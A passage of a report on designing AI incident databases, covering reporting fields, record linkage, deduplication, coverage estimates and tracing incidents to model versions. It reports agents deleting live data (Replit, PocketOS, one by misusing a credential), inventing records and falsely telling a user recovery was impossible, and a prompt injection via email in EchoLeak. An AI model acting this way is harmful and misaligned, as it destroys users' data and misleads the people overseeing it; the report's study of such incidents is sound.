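In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), Agarwal and Nene propose a longer list for general use, with 26 public fields and four confidential ones about the submitter. They compared the public fields with those of the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository and found that both databases lacked fields for the application's version, the severity of the incident and its causes. The comparison dates from September 2024 and covers the AIID's core fields but not its optional schemes. The AIID now also has a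 field for implicated systems.

Adding those three fields would help, but the proposed schema is a single flat list. If two AI applications were involved in an incident and the record lists two versions and three causes, nobody can tell which cause belongs to which application.

### What an investigator needs from the company

Ezell and colleagues start instead from possible causes and identify the information that could confirm or exclude them. They group this information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools. The table below compares the main items with what the public repositories hold.

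| Information | What it can settle | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and user's prompts | Which instructions the model received | Excerpts at best |
| Web pages, emails and other material the agent read | Whether something in it redirected the agent | Usually a summary |
| Logs of the surrounding software | Whether the software dropped an instruction or hid an error | Absent |
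| Reasoning traces, outputs and actions, with times | Where the agent's course changed | Excerpts at best |
| Exact version, settings and random seed | Which system an investigator should re-run | Usually only a product name |
| Change logs and training records | Whether a recent update introduced the problem | Only what the developer has published |
| Tool versions, permissions and credentials | What the agent could do, and how it got access | Tool access unknown in every AIR record |
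| State of each tool before, during and after, with errors | Whether a tool malfunctioned | Absent |

Ezell and colleagues find that databases such as the AIID and the OECD's monitor lack the activity logs, system details and tool information on their list. The databases include excerpts of this material only when a news story or court filing quotes it.

The public advisories on EchoLeak, for example, allowed Ezell and colleagues to establish that hidden instructions in an email led Copilot to reveal data. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. Even the traces would not be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its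 answer.

Because much of this material is too sensitive to publish, Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain redacted logs, the exact version and basic facts about the tools, while the company keeps the full logs for investigators who ask for them. A public record could then at least show that a log exists and who holds it.

A single company may not have all the evidence needed to trace a failure. Leung and colleagues point out that a business using another company's model can log its own requests, tool calls and permissions, but usually can't see the model's internals or the vendor's safety filters. They recommend contracts that require the vendor to keep and produce its records after an incident. Users may also hold evidence, such as browser settings or the software libraries on their machines.

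### How aviation codes an occurrence

Aviation makes records from many countries comparable by coding the order of events. States send data on accidents and incidents to the International Civil Aviation Organization through its ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting) system, which uses a fixed vocabulary called the ADREP taxonomy. ECCAIRS is European software for storing and exchanging records in that vocabulary. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires national occurrence databases to be compatible with both the taxonomy and the software.

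In the classic form of the taxonomy, a coder splits an occurrence into events, puts them in order and records the phase of flight for each. The coder can then attach descriptive factors, which cover what was happening with the aircraft, the people or the surroundings, and explanatory factors, which cover why. For example, if a jet approaches too fast, touches down late and runs off the end of a wet runway, the coder records three events. The wet surface belongs with the third event, and the crew's decision to continue the approach belongs with the first.

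The PocketOS deletion would fit this pattern well. Its events would be a failed login, a search for credentials, the use of a credential meant for something else, and a deletion. With enough records in this form, an analyst could look for every case in which an agent met an error and then used a credential outside its purpose, including cases that caused no harm, which a search by harm would miss.

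People disagree about how much of a record to put into codes. Codes make large collections searchable, and they work across languages, so a Finnish analyst can count incidents recorded in Portuguese without reading the language. But two coders may choose different codes for the same incident, especially from a long list, and new kinds of failure have no code yet. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the AI methods in use before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

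A free narrative preserves details that nobody thought to put on the list, and coders can later return to it with a better list. But writers leave things out. Language models now make it easier to recode narratives when the list changes, but they can't recover a permission setting that the writer never mentioned. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the form list possible causal areas, such as data, model, usage context and governance, instead of asking an open question about likely causality.

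It seems best for a record to keep both a category and a written description, as aviation does. The mandatory fields in Regulation 376/2014 include an event type and a narrative. Kumar and colleagues similarly sort triggers into the eight families but keep the original wording, so someone can later re-sort the 113 records that ended up in AIR's residual family.

### Recording what nobody knows

If a news story doesn't mention a safeguard, there may have been no safeguard, or the journalist may not have asked. A record should contain "no" only when a source supports it, such as a settings file with the approval step switched off. Kumar and colleagues follow this rule, so many of AIR's fields are marked "unknown".

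How an analyst treats missing information can greatly change a result. For 390 of AIR's 487 records, the sources contain no information about controls. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the other 97 records describe a control that failed. An analyst who counts the 390 as "no failure" would conclude that controls failed in 60 of 487 cases, or 12%. One who excludes them would get 60 of 97, or 62%. Without any assumption about the 390, the share could be anywhere from 12% to 92%.

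Dropping records with missing values works only if they resemble the rest. They probably don't, since a control that failed is more newsworthy than one that was never relevant. Kumar and colleagues leave control outcomes out of their quantitative analysis because too few records include them. Tool access has no known values, so it can't support any comparison.

Marking which records are in doubt is more useful when less of the data is missing. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which the agent's causal role was debatable. Under their own labels, 33% of the incidents in which the agent acted involved realised harm. When they reassigned the debatable records to move this figure as far as possible in each direction, it ranged from 27% to 42%, which is still usable.

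The AIID handles missing names differently. Its editors leave the field empty or use a supported class such as "scammers". They avoid "Unknown" and are removing old tags that use it, because every tag is an entity with its own page and "Unknown" would look like a single developer with many incidents. But an empty field is ambiguous: the sources may not give the name, or an editor may not have looked for it, since older records can lack a system tag that the evidence would support.

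A separate status column would solve this without creating a false entity. It could record why a fact is missing: the sources don't state it, nobody has checked, a company is withholding it, someone deleted the logs, or the field doesn't apply. Sidhu and colleagues also want reporters to mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, which would let them give an approximate date without implying that it's exact. European aviation law permits "unknown" in mandatory fields when the reporter hasn't supplied the information, but encourages authorities to fill them in later.

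### The Replit deletion as a record

Much about the July 2025 deletion on Replit remains unknown, even though the incident was well publicised. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent to build his own project. Leung and colleagues summarise the public accounts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on X and announced changes to the product.

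In the record below, "established" means that the company confirmed the fact or that it follows directly from something the company confirmed. "Alleged" means that it rests on the user's account or on press reports. "Unknown" means that these sources are not enough to determine it.

| Table | Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | What happened | Replit's agent deleted data from a live database | Established |
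| Incident | Extent | Records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | Alleged |
| Configuration | Model version and system prompt | | Unknown |
| Configuration | Access | The agent could alter live data during development work | Established |
| Configuration | Full permissions | | Unknown |
| Events | Instruction | Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes | Alleged |
| Events | Text that reached the model | | Unknown |
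| Events | Commands | The agent issued several without approval for each | Alleged |
| Events | Invented data | The agent created about 4,000 fictitious user records | Alleged |
| Events | Order of the invention and the deletion | | Unknown |
| Events | Statement to the user | The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data | Alleged |
| Factors | No enforced barrier between development and live data | Contributed to the deletion | Established |
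| Factors | Tendency to override instructions | | Unknown |
| Corrective actions | Change to the product | Replit began separating development databases from live ones | Established |
| Corrective actions | Effect on later deletions | | Unknown |

The reports and evidence tables would support these rows. The row on the deletion would link to Masad's post, and the row on the freeze would link to Lemkin's posts and the articles that drew on them. AIR's coders classed the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued consequential commands without approval for each one but was carrying out a task the user had given it.

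The record should include the agent's false statement about recovery as an event, because it could have affected what Lemkin did next, but investigators should not use it as evidence of what the agent had done. Leung and colleagues argue that if an agent invents data or misstates whether recovery is possible, investigators have to rely on logs, database states and backups instead of the agent's account. Investigators should be just as cautious about any explanation the agent gives for its own behavior.

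The missing barrier counts as a contributing factor because it would have kept the agent from reaching, and so deleting, the live data. The case for blaming the model's tendencies is weaker, because the public accounts do not show whether the instruction to freeze changes reached the model. Leung and colleagues gave the incident two points out of three for evidence because Replit appeared to have platform records. If so, the exact text sent to the model and a timestamped list of its commands could fill in several of the unknown fields.

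## Deciding which reports describe the same event

A record like the Replit one draws on several reports, and someone has to decide that they all concern the same deletion, which isn't always obvious. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two headlines about the same accident, in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One reported that 54 workers received treatment, and the other that 24 went to hospital.

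Record linkage means deciding which records refer to the same event, system or organisation when no shared identifier settles it. A false link joins two records that do not belong together, so one accident goes uncounted and the details of both get mixed up. A missed link leaves matching records separate, so one accident is counted twice. Either mistake can distort later work on causes. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency cites a review of 141 US reports of a blood disorder in people who had taken quinine. Researchers identified 20% of the reports as duplicates, so counting the raw reports would have overstated the evidence against the drug.

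Editors also need a rule for where one event ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could treat this as one incident or as one per family. Repositories handle such cases differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor tends to include composite stories alongside single incidents, and that the AIID occasionally gives a cluster of related events one title. No matching method can resolve such cases, because editors must first choose what to count as one incident.

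### From a new report to a group of linked records

Two records must share fields before anyone can compare them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AIAAIC Repository and the AIID have different data structures. For example, users can filter AIAAIC entries by the year an event occurred, while AIID records have a full date. A matching year is much weaker evidence that two records describe the same event than a matching full date.

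The next step is blocking, or choosing which pairs of reports to compare. Comparing all 3,805 reports in Russo and colleagues' dataset would take about 7.2 million comparisons, and doubling the number of reports would roughly quadruple the work. A program therefore sorts reports into blocks, such as all those with the same vendor, and compares only reports in the same block. This can miss links that no later step will catch. If one article on the PocketOS deletion named Cursor and another named only Anthropic, blocking by vendor would keep them apart. Using several overlapping blocks, such as "same vendor" and "same week", reduces this risk but requires more comparisons.

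The program then compares the fields of each remaining pair and combines the results into a score. It links pairs above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one and sends the rest to a person.

AIID editors do much the same by hand. Before creating a record, they search the existing ones for likely organisations, system names, places, court cases and distinctive phrases. Atherton and McGregor tell them to add a report to an existing incident if the event is the same, to create a new incident if it isn't, and to ask for editorial review if they can't tell. A later lawsuit, recall or apology normally belongs to the original incident.

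Finally, the program has to turn linked pairs into groups. If report A matches B and B matches C, then A should match C, but the program may have scored A and C as different events. The simplest solution is to group all reports connected by a chain of links, but then a single bad link can merge two events. For example, an article about a robotaxi company's crashes on Monday and Thursday might match other articles about each crash, and the chain would put both crashes in one group. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) reviews alternatives such as correlation clustering, which looks for groups with as many links as possible inside them and as few as possible between them. An incident database can also avoid merging the two crashes by letting the article belong to both incidents.

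### How much each agreement is worth

Agreement on some fields is better evidence of a match than agreement on others. Two reports that name the same day are probably more likely to describe the same event than two that both mention financial loss. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Fellegi and Sunter worked out how to weigh such evidence, formalising a method that Newcombe and colleagues had used ten years earlier to link birth records in British Columbia to marriage records. Binette and Steorts report that Newcombe's project found about 98.3% of the true matches and that about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

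The theory uses two probabilities for each field:

- **m** is the probability that two records agree on the field if they describe the same event. It is below 1 because sources make mistakes and leave things out.
- **u** is the probability that two records agree on the field if they describe different events. It is above 0 because of coincidence.

A comparison of two records produces a pattern of agreements and disagreements, such as "same vendor, same place, different date". By Bayes' rule, the odds that the records match after the comparison are

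odds after = odds before × (probability of the pattern if they match ÷ probability of the pattern if they don't).

Fellegi and Sunter simplified this by assuming conditional independence. Among matching pairs, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more or less likely, and the same must hold among non-matching pairs. The probability of the whole pattern is then the product of the probabilities for each field. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each field contributes its own weight:

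- log(m/u) if the two records agree on it
- log((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if they disagree
- zero if either record lacks the information.

The sum is the match weight. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any fixed rates of false and missed links, deciding by this weight leaves the fewest pairs for a person to review. This is because each pattern the program accepts adds true links in proportion to m and false links in proportion to u. Accepting the patterns with the highest m/u first therefore yields the most true links for the number of false links tolerated.

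Suppose a new report describes an event already in a database of 1,500 incidents. Only one incident is the true match, so the starting odds for any one incident are 1 to 1,499. The values in the table are invented. The weights are base-2 logarithms, so each extra point doubles the odds.

| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if the records agree | Weight if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | +3.2 | −4.2 |
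| Date | 0.85 | 0.01 | 85 | +6.4 | −2.7 |
| Place | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | +4.0 | −2.2 |
| Harm type | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | +2.2 | −3.0 |

If all four fields agree, the odds rise by a factor of 9.5 × 85 × 16 × 4.5 = 58,140, to about 39 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. If only the date disagrees, its factor drops from 85 to 0.15/0.99, or about 0.15, and the probability falls to about 6%.

| Result of the comparison | Probability that it is the same event |
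|---|---|
| All four fields agree | 97% |
| Only the harm type disagrees | 52% |
| Only the place disagrees | 34% |
| The date is missing and the rest agree | 31% |
| Only the vendor disagrees | 18% |
| Only the date disagrees | 6% |

Two reports are five times as likely to describe the same event when a date is missing as when their dates conflict. A program that treated blank fields as disagreements would therefore reject many true matches, especially in a database with as many unknowns as AIR.

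The thresholds should depend on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a false link does four times as much harm as a missed link, and having an editor review a pair counts as a fifth as bad as a missed link. If the editor is always right, the best policy is to link pairs that are more than 95% likely to match, reject those less than 20% likely and review the rest. The program would then link 58% of true matches on its own, send 21% to the editor and reject the other 21%. It would reject that many because true matches often disagree on something, and the editor would never see the rejected pairs.

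More fields would help, and so would better comparisons, such as giving partial credit for dates a day apart. Larger databases also need more detail. If the same four fields agreed in a collection of 20,000 incidents, the probability of a match would be about 74% instead of 97%, because there would be many more chances for coincidence.

### Estimating m and u without known matches

Counting over a set of hand-checked pairs gives estimates of m and u. Without such a set, u is still fairly easy to estimate, because almost all pairs in a large database are non-matches. If two randomly chosen incidents have the same vendor 10% of the time, u for the vendor is about 0.10.

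Estimating m is harder because nobody knows which pairs match. Fellegi and Sunter found a solution that uses at least three fields. With exactly three, the seven unknowns are m and u for each field and the number of true matches. A computer can count seven things in the data: how often pairs agree on each field, on each combination of two fields, and on all three. If records agreed only by coincidence, the share of pairs agreeing on all three fields would equal the product of the shares agreeing on each field. Any excess must come from true matches, and its size helps determine the unknowns.

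Later researchers replaced these equations with the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It starts with rough guesses for m and u and uses them to calculate how likely each pair is to match. It then re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

The AIID may not need either method to estimate m, because its editors have already assigned thousands of reports to incidents. Those assignments could serve as known matches. They would contain the editors' mistakes, though, and a program that learned from the assignments would probably repeat some of those mistakes.

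Both methods for unlabelled data assume conditional independence, which AI incidents can easily violate. In the example, about a tenth of the other incidents have the same vendor as the new report. Suppose this vendor runs robotaxis, 80% of its incidents involve the same type of harm as the report, and half of them happen in the same city. About 60 of the 1,499 other incidents would then agree with the report on vendor, place and harm type, whereas only one or two would under conditional independence. If the report agreed with an incident on all four fields, the true probability of a match would be about 49%, but the program would still give 97%.

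Fellegi and Sunter expected their method to withstand such violations if the records contained enough identifying information. According to Binette and Steorts, a later study supported this, finding that modelling the dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields distinguished records poorly but made little difference when they distinguished them well. Dependence is therefore a greater concern in an AI incident database, where values such as "OpenAI", "United States" and "financial loss" distinguish records poorly, unlike a person's full name and date of birth.

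Binette and Steorts also report that actual error rates often differ from those the theory predicts. For the 1990 US census, statisticians ended up setting the thresholds by reviewing lists of candidate pairs. People who maintain an AI incident database could review a few hundred pairs to set their own thresholds and measure how many of their links are wrong.

### Matching reports by their text

Another approach is to compare text, since news articles don't have separate fields for vendor and harm type. Russo and colleagues tested this on 815 AIID incidents and 3,805 reports. For each report, a program ranked all the incidents by similarity, and the researchers checked whether the correct incident was near the top.

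The baseline was a standard keyword search, which scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. It put the right incident in the top three 58.4% of the time. Embedding models did better. They convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The best one, after training on AIID data, put the right incident in the top three 98.2% of the time, but only 77.2% when it was given titles without the full descriptions.

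This would be very useful to an editor, who could check three candidates instead of searching hundreds of records. But every report in the dataset belonged to at least one incident already among those records, so the test never included a report with no existing match.

In real use, the first report on any event has no match. With 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, about a fifth of all reports are first reports. If the AIID automatically attached each new report to the most similar incident, it would file all of these under existing incidents and never create new ones. To avoid this, a program would need a similarity threshold below which it proposes a new incident, and Russo and colleagues did not test one.

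The test was probably easier than real use in other ways. The researchers divided reports, rather than incidents, between training and testing, so the model could have trained on other articles about the events it was tested on. The test also compared each report with a finished incident record, which AIID editors may have written using that same report.

Results were lower when Russo and colleagues added the training reports in date order. With the earliest 571 reports, the model put the right incident in the top three 92.1% of the time. This fell to 88.3% with 1,713 reports and rose to 95.3% with all 2,855, still below the 98.2% from the main experiment, which used about as much training data. Only the training reports were in date order, so this experiment didn't test the model on future reports either. A more realistic test would replay the AIID's history, showing the model one report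 at a time along with only the incidents already in the database that day.

For AIR, Kumar and colleagues used simpler matching and relied more on human review. They searched 17 types of source, including other incident databases, security advisories and court records, and collected 602 candidate events. They flagged possible duplicates when candidates had identical identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, or similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed link and merged 115 candidates into others, leaving 487 records.

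The team published each merge decision, so outsiders can check for false links. Missed links are harder to find, because the curator reviewed only pairs that the matching rules had flagged. A second person later checked all 487 records and may have caught some remaining duplicates, but Kumar and colleagues give no error rate for the linking.

AIR's totals also depend on its rules for separating records. A malware campaign gets one record however many victims it has. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about realised harm.

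### Duplicate reports of drug reactions

Drug-safety researchers have worked on the harder question of whether a report has a match at all. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, holds 44 million reports from 160 countries of suspected reactions to medicines and vaccines. The same case can arrive from a doctor, a drug company and a journal article, often without a name or a shared identifier.

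Norén, Orre and Bate (2005) developed a "hit-miss" model for finding these duplicates. It treats agreement on a rare drug as stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one. Given a report with a known duplicate, the model ranked the duplicate first 94.7% of the time. When it had to tell duplicates from random pairs, it found only 63% of the duplicates, and 29% of the pairs it flagged were wrong. Russo and colleagues' 98.2% also comes from ranking candidates when a match is known to exist, so their method may be less accurate when it has to decide whether there is a match at all.

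The model's successor, vigiMatch, has been running for more than ten years. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026), the team behind vigiMatch compares that version with a new one. To measure how often each version was right, the team fed it random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and a doctor checked the flagged pairs. The new version went through 20.5 billion pairs of drug reports before it had flagged 100.

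| | Older version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs that were duplicates | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Known duplicates found, across test sets | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

After two decades of work, nearly half of the flagged pairs of drug reports are still not duplicates, partly because duplicates are rare among billions of pairs and partly because the anonymised reports contain so little information. People struggle with these reports too. The doctor and a second annotator reached an agreement score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the system, tells users in *Deduplication through vigiMatch* that it finds suspected duplicates, not confirmed ones.

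The older version's worst failures came from using the same value of u everywhere. It estimated how rare a drug was from worldwide figures, but a drug that is rare worldwide may be common in one country. In one African country with 19,042 reports, it would have removed 5,679 as duplicates. The researchers checked 15 of the pairs it flagged there, and none was a duplicate. The new version uses each country's own reporting rates and would remove 286, although only 6 of the 15 pairs they checked were duplicates.

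AI incident databases have the same problem with vendors and places. In the earlier example, agreement on a vendor involved in 20% of all incidents would add little evidence, while agreement on one involved in 3 of the 1,500 would add much more. With the rare vendor, two records that disagreed only on the date would have a 78% chance of describing the same event, instead of 6%. But a program might also treat two reports of manipulated media in Kosovo as a strong match because Kosovo is rare in the AIID as a whole, even though separate incidents of that kind were common there during the election that Atherton researched.

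Barrett and colleagues made other changes that an AI database could copy. They compared all the dates in a report, including those in the narrative, and gave partial credit for dates a few days apart. They also stopped comparing outcomes, because a patient's condition can change between the first report and a follow-up. The number of victims in an AI incident can change in the same way, as the Amazon headlines suggest.

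A shared identifier would remove much of the work of matching reports. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a review, recommends giving each case a unique number that stays the same when organisations pass the report on. But when Barrett and colleagues linked drug reports through case numbers from earlier transmissions, they estimated that only 76% of the links were right, partly because different organisations used similar numbers.

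*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposes an identifier that could let AI databases avoid that problem. It has three parts: the organisation that issued the number, the incident and the variant. Two databases could then each have an incident 45 without anyone confusing the two incidents. Someone would still have to recognise when the databases had recorded the same event under different numbers.

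### Variants assume a cause

AIID editors also use linking to decide whether two separate events are variants of each other, which creates a problem for anyone studying causes. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because popular systems can fail in the same way thousands of times. In their example, if a facial recognition system at a checkpoint repeatedly misidentified people, editors could not investigate every case from scratch, so they would file the later cases under the first.

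This is a sensible way to save work, but the 2022 definition requires variants to share "the same causative factors", and the current guide requires substantially similar ones. An editor therefore has to judge the cause before linking the events. With press reports, the editor will often have to guess the cause from the harm. Paeth and colleagues note that reports on crashes involving the same vehicle model often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another.

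Suppose a coding agent deletes two customers' databases, once because the model failed to follow an instruction and once because the surrounding software didn't pass the instruction to the model. The news reports look the same, so an editor marks the second deletion as a variant of the first. An analyst later finds the two variants and concludes that the model repeatedly fails to follow instructions, but that conclusion rests on the editor's assumption that both deletions had the same cause.

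Requiring similar harm causes the opposite problem. If the same agent ignored the same kind of instruction but deleted only a spare test copy, the event would probably not count as a variant, because it caused little or no harm. An analyst who looked only at variants would miss a case with the same cause.

A better approach is to record the resemblance and the cause separately. Editors could group events by what the sources establish, such as the system, the sequence of actions and the harm. Other people could then assess the cause of each event without seeing the groups. If they kept finding the same cause within a group, that would be evidence of a recurring failure. Until then, the "variant" label is useful for finding similar cases, but counts of causes based on it would be unreliable.

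The AIID's weaker label, "related", gives some protection against overconfident links. Atherton and McGregor are similarly cautious about merging organisations' records. The AIID's software suggests pairs with similar names, but a pair may be a parent company and its subsidiary, or two unrelated institutions with generic names. Editors have to check each pair, partly because the ordinary interface has no way to undo a merge.

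### Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded

Once two databases have been linked, researchers might use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and release them. If a fifth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

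For databases, the calculation is

estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) ÷ incidents in both.

In an invented example, database A has 960 incidents, database B has 800, and 480 appear in both. A contains 60% of B's incidents. If A also contains 60% of all incidents, there are 960 ÷ 0.6 = 1,600 incidents in total. The two databases have 1,280 between them, so about 320 incidents are in neither.

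The calculation requires that an incident's presence in one database be independent of its presence in the other. AI incident databases violate this requirement. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, both the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository draw mainly on news and trade media. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found from correspondence with contributors that most people who submit reports to the AIID do so after coming across an article. Widely reported incidents are therefore likely to enter both databases, while incidents the press never covers are likely to enter neither.

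Suppose the press covered exactly 1,600 incidents in the example and another 3,400 received no coverage. Databases A and B would still have the same overlap, so the estimate would still be 1,600. That would be a good estimate of the number of incidents in the news, but the true total would be 5,000. A third database that relied on the same newspapers would not reveal the other 3,400.

Some databases also copy from each other. AIR's team searched other incident databases for candidates, so an overlap between AIR and the AIID may only show that AIR's curators had read the AIID. Such copying makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Differences in scope have the opposite effect. AIR excludes deepfakes, for example, so comparing all its records with all of the AIID's would shrink the overlap and inflate the estimate. Kumar and colleagues do not estimate a total from AIR's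 own duplicates, because its sources overlap and are not random samples.

Linkage errors also change the estimate. If the matching missed a quarter of the 480 shared incidents, the overlap would fall to 360 and the estimate would rise from 1,600 to about 2,130. Binette and Steorts describe work on killings in El Salvador's civil war in which the researcher removed duplicates from the testimony before estimating the number of unrecorded deaths. They recommend carrying the uncertainty from the linking into the final estimate, so that the total doesn't look more precise than it is.

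For AI incidents, a more informative comparison would use a list that doesn't depend on the press, such as insurance claims or confidential reports to a regulator. If the AIID contained only 2% of the database deletions on an insurer's list, that would be much better evidence of its coverage than its overlap with another collection of news stories. The insurer's list would also have gaps, because it would leave out uninsured customers and losses too small to claim.

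## Linking an incident to a model version and its properties

After editors decide which reports describe an event, anyone studying a model property still has to find out which model was running. Journalists usually name a product, and it takes several steps to get from the product's name to the model's properties. The PocketOS deletion is an example.

| Step | PocketOS deletion | What can break the link to the next step |
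|---|---|---|
| Product name | Cursor | The product changes but keeps its name |
| System configuration | That day's Cursor software, with its instructions, tools and permissions | The product offers several models, or switches between them |
| Model version | Reportedly Claude Opus 4.6 | The developer doesn't disclose what it built the model from |
| Base model | Not public | Later training changed the model's behavior |
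| Documented properties | Test results that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 | |

A base model is the model a developer trains on a huge amount of text before training it further to follow instructions and use tools. The documented properties come mostly from system cards, in which developers describe a model's training, test results and known problems.

An error in any of the four links carries through to the end of the chain. If each link is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 66% of the time.

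### Where the chain breaks

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 on a model from its GPT-3.5 series and has replaced the underlying model many times since. The AIID's editors tag incidents with names like "ChatGPT", so a count of incidents with that tag covers the product across its different models. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026.

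Companies also rename existing products, as Google did in 2024 when Bard became Gemini. If editors merge the tags for the old and new names, the incident count for the name they keep jumps even though no new incidents have occurred. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to record the date they took their data.

Even a version name can be ambiguous. Anthropic released a model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a different one with the same name that October. A report from that autumn that mentions only "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could refer to either model. Between the two releases, Anthropic also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. According to Ezell and colleagues, the change gave Claude instructions for answering questions about news from after its training.

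A change to a model's instructions can look like a change to the model itself. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt. An analyst who knew only the model version might have blamed its training data. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model but kept the name.

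Some products switch between models during use. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 to ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and smaller models handled requests from users who had reached their usage limits. A user who complained about "GPT-5" might not have known which model had answered, and a long conversation could include answers from several.

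Derivatives cause a different problem, because anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further (fine-tune it) and release the result under a new name. The name can also suggest the wrong original model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its large R1 model along with six smaller ones trained on R1's answers. The smaller models have "R1" in their names, but DeepSeek built them from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. If someone reports that "DeepSeek R1" failed while running on a laptop, the model was probably one of these, because the full R1 is far too large for an ordinary laptop.

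Sometimes nobody outside the developer knows whose model was involved. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in to its systems five days before OpenAI revealed that the agents involved were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). During those five days, an AIID editor would have had to leave out the developer's name, because Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to infer it from a system's style or from which companies dominate the market.

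OpenAI's statement still didn't link the break-in to a specific model and its properties. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model may have no system card for outsiders to consult. An investigator would also need to know which model carried out each step before attributing the break-in to a property of either.

### What could carry the link

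Several kinds of record could connect an incident to a model version. They differ a lot in how widely people use them.

| Record | What it can identify | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier in a response | The model version that answered a request | Common in developers' programming interfaces |
| Log identifier | One conversation or request | Common inside companies |
| Change log | What changed between versions | Public notes are common, training details are mostly private |
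| System card | Test results and known problems | Usual for major releases by leading developers |
| Lineage record | The model from which someone derived another | A voluntary field on Hugging Face |
| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets and software in a product | Standard formats exist, but the AIID and AIR have no field for one |
| Agent identifier | The agent or company behind an action | Early use by a few companies |

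When a company's software sends a request to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the response includes the name of the model that produced it, which is the most direct evidence of the version involved. The company should log this name as well as the one in its request, because a request can use an alias such as "latest", which points to a different model after the next release. Users of the company's product rarely see either name.

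The model identifier doesn't cover the instructions, tools and safety filters around the model, which also affect its behavior. It can also fail to reflect faults in how the developer runs the model. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse for some users over the previous weeks, but the affected responses would have had the usual model names.

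Ezell and colleagues want developers to store each log with the time and identifiers for the session and the model or component that produced it. OpenAI already lets users include a conversation ID when they report a problem, so its staff can find the matching log. A journalist could ask a victim for the same ID and publish it, although only OpenAI could use it to find the log.

A log identifier helps only while the log still exists. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some approved customers unless the law required it. Only those customers' own records could then show which model had answered. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent has access to something risky, such as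 a user's accounts, even if nobody has reported an incident.

Ezell and colleagues say change logs should cover each model version's new training data, feedback and learning methods, as well as changes to the surrounding software. Public release notes tend to describe features instead. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own chatbot, but a company that builds a coding agent on Claude writes its own instructions and usually keeps them private.

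System cards come closest to describing model properties, but the developer chooses what to test, so a card may not cover whether a model continues after errors. The results also apply only to the test setup. A model that usually stopped at errors in a test might continue if a customer instructed it to finish the job without asking questions.

Lineage records and bills of materials would help most with models derived from other models. On Hugging Face, someone who uploads a model can name the model it came from and say whether they fine-tuned it, compressed it or merged it with another. The accuracy of this record depends on the uploader's honesty and care. A bill of materials lists a product's components. Software companies already use these lists to find which of their products contain a faulty library, and two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have sections for AI models and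 datasets. If a base model turned out to have a flaw, a company with such lists could find every affected product in minutes. The lists also need dates, so that investigators can tell what a product contained when an incident happened.

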